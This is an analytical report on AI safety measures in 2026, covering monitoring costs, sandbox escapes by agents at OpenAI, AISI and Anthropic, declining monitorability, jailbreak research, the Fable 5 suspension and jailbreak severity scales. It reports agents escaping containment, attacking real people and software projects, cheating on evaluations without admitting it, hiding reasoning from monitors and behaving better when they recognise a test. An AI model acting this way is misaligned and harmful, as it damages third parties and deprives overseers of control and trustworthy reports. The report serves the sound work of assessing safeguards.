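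### From a warning sign to a pause

OpenAI's new monitoring system works in stages, much like the filters on customers' requests. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. The investigators check the agent's actions, any reasoning it has written and the whole session for signs such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards.

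OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a problem. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

An agent could therefore continue for an hour after the system detects it, in addition to the time detection takes. That would have been a great improvement in July, when 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. But it is still slow compared with how quickly an agent can act. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that another of the company's models, trained to work for very long periods, needed only an hour to find a flaw in its sandbox and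 post its work publicly.

Anthropic built a faster system for its tests. When its classifier recognises an attempt to escape, the system blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. But every false alarm also ends a legitimate task, whereas OpenAI's staff have time to check first. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

OpenAI has also rebuilt its containment so that a single failure should do less damage. Risky code must run on isolated virtual machines. Each sandbox has its own network limits, and a separate set covers the whole cluster. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can reach. It is developing tools that use its own models to attack these defences regularly, because a later change to the system could reopen a gap that engineers have closed.

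### What 20 percent means

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it covers, meaning the computing used to run a model, as opposed to updating its parameters. The effect on the whole company depends on how much of its computing it monitors:

added computing = 20% × share of all computing that is monitored

A hypothetical developer with 100,000 processors uses 40,000 to serve customers, 30,000 to update models and do other research, and 30,000 to run agents in training and tests. If it monitors only the agents, it needs 6,000 more processors, an increase of 6 percent.

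If the company can't get more processors, it has to split its 30,000 between the agents, which get 25,000, and their monitors, which get 5,000. The agents then do about 17 percent less work, so experiments take a fifth longer. The research team will feel a much larger safety tax than appears in the company's accounts.

| Share of computing that is monitored | Extra processors needed | Added to the total |
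|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 2% |
| 30% | 6,000 | 6% |
| 70% (agents and customers) | 14,000 | 14% |

The last row assumes that monitoring customers' use would cost as much as monitoring agents in training. It could cost far less, since Anthropic's classifiers for customer traffic add only about 1 percent. But OpenAI's investigators do more work than these classifiers, because they reconstruct long sessions in which each step may look harmless. The Next Web reported that OpenAI won't bill customers for the extra computing.

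Developers can save money by monitoring only some of their models' activity, but they then have to predict which activity is dangerous. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on coding agents inside the company and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the greatest risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test that OpenAI didn't monitor this way. Gooen's proposal to spend heavily on only the riskiest tasks would also require developers to identify those tasks in advance.

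### AISI's own incident

In late July, AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks to see what an attacker with ordinary tools could achieve. The developers' cybersecurity filters were off, and the models had internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

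The other two actions came from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. In total, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, Sol in one of 35, and the five remaining models in none of their 44. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so these counts are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear.

No agent broke out of the sandbox or tried to. AISI had left the agents' internet access open and hadn't told them what they mustn't do online. It had judged this acceptable for earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions also led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules, though some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

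The harmful activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It has since begun adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and it now requires a specific justification for internet access.

In October, AISI replayed the scenario and found that newer Claude models attacked less (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). The newer models' outputs also stated more often that the scenario was a test, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model treats the situation as real.

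Anthropic found a similar improvement when it examined four other incidents, all in tests built by an outside partner. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic recreated elements of that test in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

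A drop from 80 to 30 percent is large for models released within months of each other, and Anthropic has some evidence that better training environments contributed. But 30 percent is still far too high for a developer to rely on the model's good behaviour alone. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet.

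### Safeguards left off, or safeguards that fail?

One explanation of these incidents is that the organisations had adequate safeguards but didn't use them. OpenAI left its reasoning monitors off during the tests, and its staff let the work continue after a warning. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's partner did so by accident. Anthropic concluded that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents, and found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in them.

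OpenAI's experience with its long-running model also supports this view. After the model repeatedly went beyond its limits, OpenAI paused access within the company and added monitoring that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. OpenAI published these results on 20 July, the day it connected its other agents to Hugging Face. It already knew how to build such monitoring but hadn't used it in the tests that went wrong.

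Other evidence suggests that the safeguards themselves aren't good enough. OpenAI had tested its sandboxes before the incident, but agents still got out. It repaired the weaknesses it knew about, and agents got out again within a day. The containment was switched on when it failed, and nobody had asked the model to escape. CyberScoop (2026) reported that OpenAI itself described the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. A commentator on LessWrong, in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, criticised the company for treating the problem as mostly prosaic.

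Anthropic also came to take its incidents more seriously as it learned more. In July, it described the first three as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given stronger hints that the internet was real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release checks hadn't revealed misalignment this severe.

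One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews models' written reasoning afterwards, would also have missed the worst incident, in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. It caught the others, so adding it to the July tests would have helped, but it wouldn't have been enough by itself.

Faulty use and faulty tools are also hard to separate, because people have to respond to what a monitor finds. Suppose agents complete a million sessions a day and a monitor raises a false alarm in one session out of 10,000. Staff would receive 100 false alarms a day and might start dismissing real alarms. OpenAI's on-call staff allowed a test to continue in June, and Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training environments. A more precise monitor would make such mistakes less likely, so poor discipline isn't their only cause.

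Better training can make monitors' work easier. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe. The month Anthropic spent repairing its environments may therefore have prevented worse incidents, as the company suspects, although some incidents still occurred.

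The July incidents are good evidence that monitoring everything would have reduced the damage, and that developers shouldn't rely on any sandbox to hold. The safeguards didn't meet the standard for robust safety, since at OpenAI containment failed and most of the other layers were off. A fairer test of present methods would be to run all of them together for a long time and count how often an agent still escapes unnoticed.

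### Why monitoring may become less effective

Even complete coverage helps only if monitors can tell what a model is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls this monitorability. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to map how monitors might lose the evidence they rely on. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

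Models can now do more without writing anything down. In a study covered by the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the same student about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't see a plan that the model doesn't write out, though solving a mathematics problem silently doesn't show that a model could plan a long attack the same way.

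Models have also become better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to. In March, OpenAI and several universities had published reassuring results on a similar question. They gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about how their reasoning should look, and the models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. AISI found that recent models still struggle to keep leaving things out over tens of thousands of words. It tested only models that had been told to leave things out, so its result doesn't show how often models do so unprompted.

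In the cheating tests that AISI published in July, models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, even though they had not been told to hide it. Less than half the time, they admitted to cheating and called it wrong when asked afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI detected the cheating by combining manual review with an automated monitor.

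In its December study, AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The rate for an unnamed newer model was 32 percent.

The 45 percent figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45 = 0.16). The 45 percent figure is more useful for judging the monitor, because a developer needs the monitor most when the model hasn't refused. AISI also tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards.

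These changes may be difficult to avoid without a large loss of performance. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which it learns most of its skills. If so, removing this ability would take more than a bit of extra safety training, and a developer might have to give up some of the progress that makes a new model worth building.

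Developers can at least avoid making the problem worse by not rewarding or punishing a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning, since the model may learn to hide what it is really doing. Anthropic works hard to prevent this, but found in spring 2026 that some of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or punished reasoning. The month-long freeze on its training environments was partly meant to fix the cause.

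Reading a model's internal activity could eventually replace some of what monitors lose. OpenAI's staged system already starts with detectors that do this, and Anthropic bases some of its monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text. But Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, wrote in December 2026 that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

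Until they are, a developer that can no longer rely on a model's written reasoning would depend more on watching what the model does. AISI's sandbox tests suggest that better containment would help with this, because the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. A stronger sandbox may therefore stop some attempts and make the rest easier to notice.

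## Do researchers understate how well safety measures work?

Much of the public evidence about safety measures comes from tests and incidents in which a measure failed. If researchers publish failures more readily than successes, or exaggerate the failures, safety measures may work better than their reputation suggests, and developers may be getting more for the safety tax than critics think. The evidence could also overstate how well the measures work, because the companies that sell AI systems do much of the testing themselves.

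In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Samuel Bowman (2021), then at New York University, described the first kind of error in research on language systems. He argued that researchers often made these systems seem less capable than they were, partly in reaction to hype. One of his examples was a 2017 experiment that altered a reading test in ways that fooled the best systems but not people. The best system tested scored 39 on the altered version. Two years later a newer one scored 69, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as evidence of current systems' limits. Bowman also sampled ten papers analysing such systems from a 2021 conference, and none studied a model released after summer 2019.

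Bowman also criticised tests made up only of questions that a particular model had got wrong. Anyone can build such a test against any model that makes mistakes, and the model will score zero on it even if it rarely makes other mistakes. He therefore proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

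His warning about old results applies to safeguards. Anthropic has redesigned its filter since members of the public broke it in February 2025, so their success is a poor guide to how well the current one works. But evidence that a safeguard works also goes out of date. A filter that held in 2021 may be easy to break now that attackers have learned more, whereas a model that could do algebra in 2021 can still do it.

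Tests designed to trick a system are more informative about its safeguards than about its abilities, because some people do search for harmful requests that a filter misses, while users rarely seek out only the tasks a system can't do. Even so, if 40 percent of specially designed attacks succeed, that doesn't mean 40 percent of harmful requests get through in ordinary use.

The two errors also have different consequences. Bowman feared that people who underrate AI's abilities would fail to prepare for its dangers. People who underrate safeguards exaggerate the danger, and may ban a useful product or persuade developers that protection isn't worth paying for. Bowman's point about credibility applies to both errors. A company that can see its safeguards working has little reason to trust researchers who call them useless, even when those researchers are right about something else.

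Bowman didn't ask whether researchers underrate safeguards. Others have made parts of the case that they do, mostly while measuring jailbreaks or defending Anthropic's Fable 5, so making the full case requires combining their arguments.

### How much ability a jailbreak leaves

Few testers check whether a jailbroken model's instructions would work, because judging instructions for a weapon takes expertise. Some jailbreaks that testers count as successful may therefore be useless to an attacker.

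Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this without asking for anything dangerous. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses:

jailbreak tax = (normal score − jailbroken score) / normal score

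The largest loss was 92 percent, on mathematics. Some jailbreaks caused almost no loss, even though they got past the refusals about as often as the damaging ones. That is also mildly good news about the safety tax, because no jailbreak could have restored the models' mathematical ability if teaching them to refuse had destroyed it.

Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that could get past Anthropic's older filters, and both greatly lowered the score of a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4, on GPQA, the difficult science test. The model normally scored 74.2 percent, but it scored 49 percent under one attack and 32.3 percent under the other. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would earn about 25 percent, and the second attack therefore removed most of the model's advantage over chance.

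Losses of this size would matter even more in a long task. Suppose a project has five steps that the model must all get right, and its chance of success on each equals its GPQA score. The unimpaired model would complete the project 22 percent of the time (0.742⁵), while the jailbroken one would complete it about 3 percent of the time under the milder attack and 0.4 percent under the other. A real attacker could narrow the gap by checking the work and trying again, but someone who needs the model's help may not be able to tell which step is wrong.

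Later evidence weakens this argument considerably. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five Claude models, using five tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning. For each jailbreak, they asked the questions in ten ways and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would.

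| Model and attack | Share of normal score lost |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, more damaging of two attacks | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4, milder attack | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, average of 28 attacks | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, average of 28 attacks | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, AISI's automated attack | 2% |

The first two rows come from a single test and the others from five, so the table can't show exactly how fast the losses shrank. But Zhu and colleagues compared the Claude models on the same tests, and the stronger ones generally lost less, partly because they can understand requests that some jailbreaks make hard to follow. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 also beat an unimpaired Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. An attacker would therefore do better to jailbreak Opus than to use Sonnet, even if Sonnet had no safeguards.

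The averages also overstate the protection, because an attacker can choose the jailbreak that least reduces the model's abilities. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe. That advice goes against their employer's interest, which makes it more credible.

Part of the argument still holds for long tasks. Performance fell more on tests that required more reasoning, and in a preliminary experiment where the model worked as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40 percent. A jailbreak may therefore reduce a model's ability to answer a question about a pathogen less than its ability to carry out a cyberattack. But all of these tests used harmless or multiple-choice tasks, so they measure the model's remaining ability, not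 the harm someone could do with it.

### Attackers and safeguards missing from the tests

Expert red-teamers are a poor stand-in for most people who might misuse a model, because a novice would probably need far longer than the hours an expert spends to bypass its safeguards. A report that an expert succeeded is accurate, but readers may wrongly conclude that anyone could. The difference shrinks if the expert publishes or sells the method, because a novice then only has to copy it.

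Testers also tend to attack one layer at a time. AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's filter, for example, didn't face account bans. If half of its 660,000 queries set off the filter and a company closed any account after 100 alarms, an ordinary attacker would need about 3,300 accounts. A criminal group might be able to get that many, but they would cost far more than the $330 AISI paid for computing, and each closed account would give the developer another chance to notice a pattern.

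Failures are probably also easier to publish than successes. Someone who finds a jailbreak can demonstrate it in minutes, while someone who finds none has shown only that one search failed. Some reports do emphasize successes, however. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), which announced FAR.AI's July comparison of four models, opened with the two that "did not fail once".

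Many failures also stay secret. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic pay people to report jailbreaks related to weapons but make them sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms cover even weaknesses it has already fixed. So while academic papers may overrepresent failures, company reports may underrepresent them, and the net effect on public opinion is unclear.

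### The nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 11 June, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got it to do security work that its filter was meant to block. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

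The next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days later.

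Amazon's researchers had asked Fable to review code for security flaws, some already public and some planted for the test. Fable refused but agreed to repair the code, which required finding the flaws. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same work to other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that Amazon had also found this behaviour in every leading model it tested.

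Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised the US government, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that Fable had done exactly what defenders need, which is to find a flaw, fix it and test the repair. Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to withdraw the order. They wrote that Anthropic's strongest models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

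If they are right, the episode is a clear example of understatement, because officials removed Fable from the market after hearing that someone had broken its safeguards, even though the break gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It also warns that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially stop them from releasing new models.

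### The government's case

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave a different account. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and Fable was the same model behind a filter. Sacks found it "difficult to fathom" how a jailbreak of a cyberweapon could not be serious (New Kerala, 2026).

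An official told the news site Axios that the administration didn't consider other models a national security threat, because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. At least five companies besides Amazon had called officials about the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

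Some people outside the government shared the underlying worry. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that if people could easily get past the safeguards, Fable might pose the same kind of risk that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. Governments already intervene when other technologies create risks of that size.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. The official quoted by Axios said the administration had spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes, with no details of the threat.

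Other disputes influenced the decision. Herrera and Nolan describe a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency controls even before Fable's release. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it expanded the list of organisations with access to Mythos, which included a South Korean company they suspected of links to China. The company denied any links. We therefore can't tell from the order how the government would have reacted to the jailbreak alone.

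Anthropic also compared the answers Amazon had obtained with what weaker models could produce, while the administration worried about what else someone might get from Fable with the same jailbreak. Amazon's report couldn't show how much more the jailbreak would yield, because weaker models could also find the flaws it described. A better test would have tried the jailbreak on programs with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. If Fable had found those flaws, the jailbreak would have been serious.

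Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities of that kind. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, though Anthropic is the only source for their judgement. There is good evidence that Amazon's particular finding was minor, because others can check the results, which come from many models. But one minor jailbreak doesn't show whether Fable's safeguards were strong overall.

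### What the reaction cost

Anthropic's customers and the defenders who used Mythos 5 lost access to the models for 19 days, although more than 100 US companies and agencies regained access to Mythos in the final week (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, so the suspension took up roughly a fifth of Fable 5's time as the company's most capable public model. OpenAI's training pause later that summer lasted two weeks and didn't take any product away from customers.

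Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour Amazon reported, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic's new filter caused more false refusals, but it stopped the method almost completely. If every other leading model would do the same work, those extra refusals added very little protection. Anthropic had to widen the filter's already wide safety margin to cover a task the company considered routine.

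Such a reaction could also discourage developers from being open about risks. The forum post *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* points out that Anthropic had placed unusually strict limits on Fable, at its own expense, and had invited scrutiny by publicising what Mythos could do. A competitor that had weaker safeguards and said less about its model's dangers kept selling. This would penalise a developer for paying the safety tax, although a government that ignored serious jailbreaks would also reward the wrong companies.

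### A scale for jailbreaks

Software engineers have long used common scales to rate security flaws, but when Amazon reported its finding, AI developers had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after Fable's return. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, published a similar draft for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It gives each jailbreak a score from zero to three on four questions, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*:

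| Question | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it add to what attackers can already do? | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About as much as a model with no safeguards |
| How many kinds of task does it work on? | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| How easy is it to use? | A skilled person must guide each attempt | A novice can run it with little effort |
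| How easy is it to find? | Requires great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two likelihood. The framework combines them into a rating from low to critical, giving the most weight to the ability the jailbreak adds. Suppose a jailbreak is public, easy to use and effective on many tasks, but only gives answers that a free tool would also give. Its four scores would add up to nine out of twelve, but under the Forum's draft, the zero for added ability keeps the rating down.

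Anthropic's version is even stricter on this point, because scoring stops if a jailbreak adds nothing. Going by Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would get the lowest rating, "informational". The same jailbreak can also get different ratings at different times. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find it in December 2021, before anyone else could, would have been serious. Every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the same output would add nothing today.

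Such a scale addresses the main complaint about jailbreak reports, that they record a broken safeguard but not what the attacker gained. It would also have given Anthropic and the government a specific point to argue about in June. They might still have disagreed, because the administration could have scored the finding by what it might lead to.

The comparison with existing tools also creates a loophole. If four companies release equally capable models in the same month and one jailbreak works on all of them, each company could argue that the other three already offer the same help and rate its own weakness as zero. Yet no attacker had that help a month earlier. Such a rating is a reasonable measure of how much one company adds to the danger, but it is a misleading measure of the total danger because it falls when rivals become less safe.

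The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. Kumari, in *Explained*, adds Microsoft's view that one should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the technique. Consequences would be the most direct measure of harm, but they can be measured only after the harm has happened and someone has noticed it.

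### Why safeguards may look better than they are

A developer that rates the severity of jailbreaks in its own models has an interest in low scores. Fear of lawsuits may add to this incentive, because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, and that they usually grade reports by rules they don't publish. Gleave says companies listen to testers, then dispute the severity and decide by themselves how fast to act. He runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has seen how companies respond, but he also has an interest in more outside testing.

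In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the company behind Grok, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. A company that makes failures hard to report will hear about fewer of them, however strong its safeguards are.

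Experts saw the value of sharing such information before most of the current safeguards existed. In December 2024, Uuk and colleagues published a survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, in which 76 experts assessed 27 measures. More than 60 percent of the experts agreed that three measures would be effective in each of the four risk areas covered: reporting incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It recorded what experts expected, and their favourite measures are mostly ways of finding out whether other safeguards work.

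Even independent tests can make safeguards look too strong. Less than a week after FAR.AI announced that it had found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned that someone had found one that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI had tried only combinations of known techniques, so its result didn't rule out such a jailbreak.

Zhu and colleagues found an even larger gap between ordinary and adaptive attacks. They tested Anthropic's latest biology filter with 25 harmful questions and 28 jailbreaks. The filter blocked nearly everything with most of the jailbreaks, but AISI's automated attack, which adjusts itself to the filter, got 92 to 100 percent of the questions through, depending on the model. Human testers had found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours with an earlier version, so an attacker's method can matter more than the time spent.

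Testing a safeguard with a single attempt can mislead in the same way. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Monitors can also miss far more when testers prepare their attacks better.

Tests of a model's own conduct can also overstate its safety, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. This may explain part of the improvement AISI saw in newer Claude models when it replayed its July incident.

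Finally, counts of misuse leave out cases that nobody detects. A developer that finds 20 serious cases in a year may have had 25 in all, if its monitors catch 80 percent, or 200, if they catch 10 percent. Some misuse certainly occurs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. These cases don't show how often safeguards stop such people, since those who give up rarely tell anyone.

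### Which error is more likely

Whether researchers understate how well filters work depends on the attacker. Reports of narrow jailbreaks tend to make filters look worse than they are against ordinary customers, who lack an expert's skill and would lose their accounts if they kept trying. The Fable 5 episode is the best-documented example. There is better evidence that researchers overstate how well filters work against a skilled group with time and many accounts, because filters that withstood fixed attacks and months of human testing have failed against automated attacks.

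Refusals taught in safety training probably look stronger than they are. Developers often report how many harmful requests a model refuses on the first attempt, but Conley and Chang found that some models with good scores on single prompts did far worse when the attacker kept talking. Anyone can cheaply remove an open-weight model's refusals. Jailbreaks used to make models less capable, which provided some hidden protection, but the strongest models now keep nearly all of their knowledge when jailbroken.

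The clearest overstatements have been about how well training makes models behave without supervision. Audits showed steady and probably real improvement, but they gave too little warning of what agents would do in July. Researchers may still underestimate how easily developers can correct a problem once they have seen it, as the partial improvement in Claude's newer models suggests.

Most published failures of containment and monitoring come from tests in which the developer had switched off other safeguards, so they make a complete system look worse than it would be. But people had also trusted some individual safeguards too much, such as OpenAI's sandboxes, and OpenAI made its encouraging estimates for monitoring only after the event. The evidence better supports the view that people overstate how well each of these measures works on its own. There is too little evidence to say whether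 they overstate or understate how well the measures work together.

The successes and failures of restricted access are both hard to see. Nobody knows how many attacks it has prevented, and a developer may not learn that an approved user has shared a password. Tom's Hardware reports that outsiders reached the restricted Mythos model in April using information from a data breach. One known leak doesn't show how common leaks are, so there is little evidence that researchers either understate or overstate how well restricted access works.
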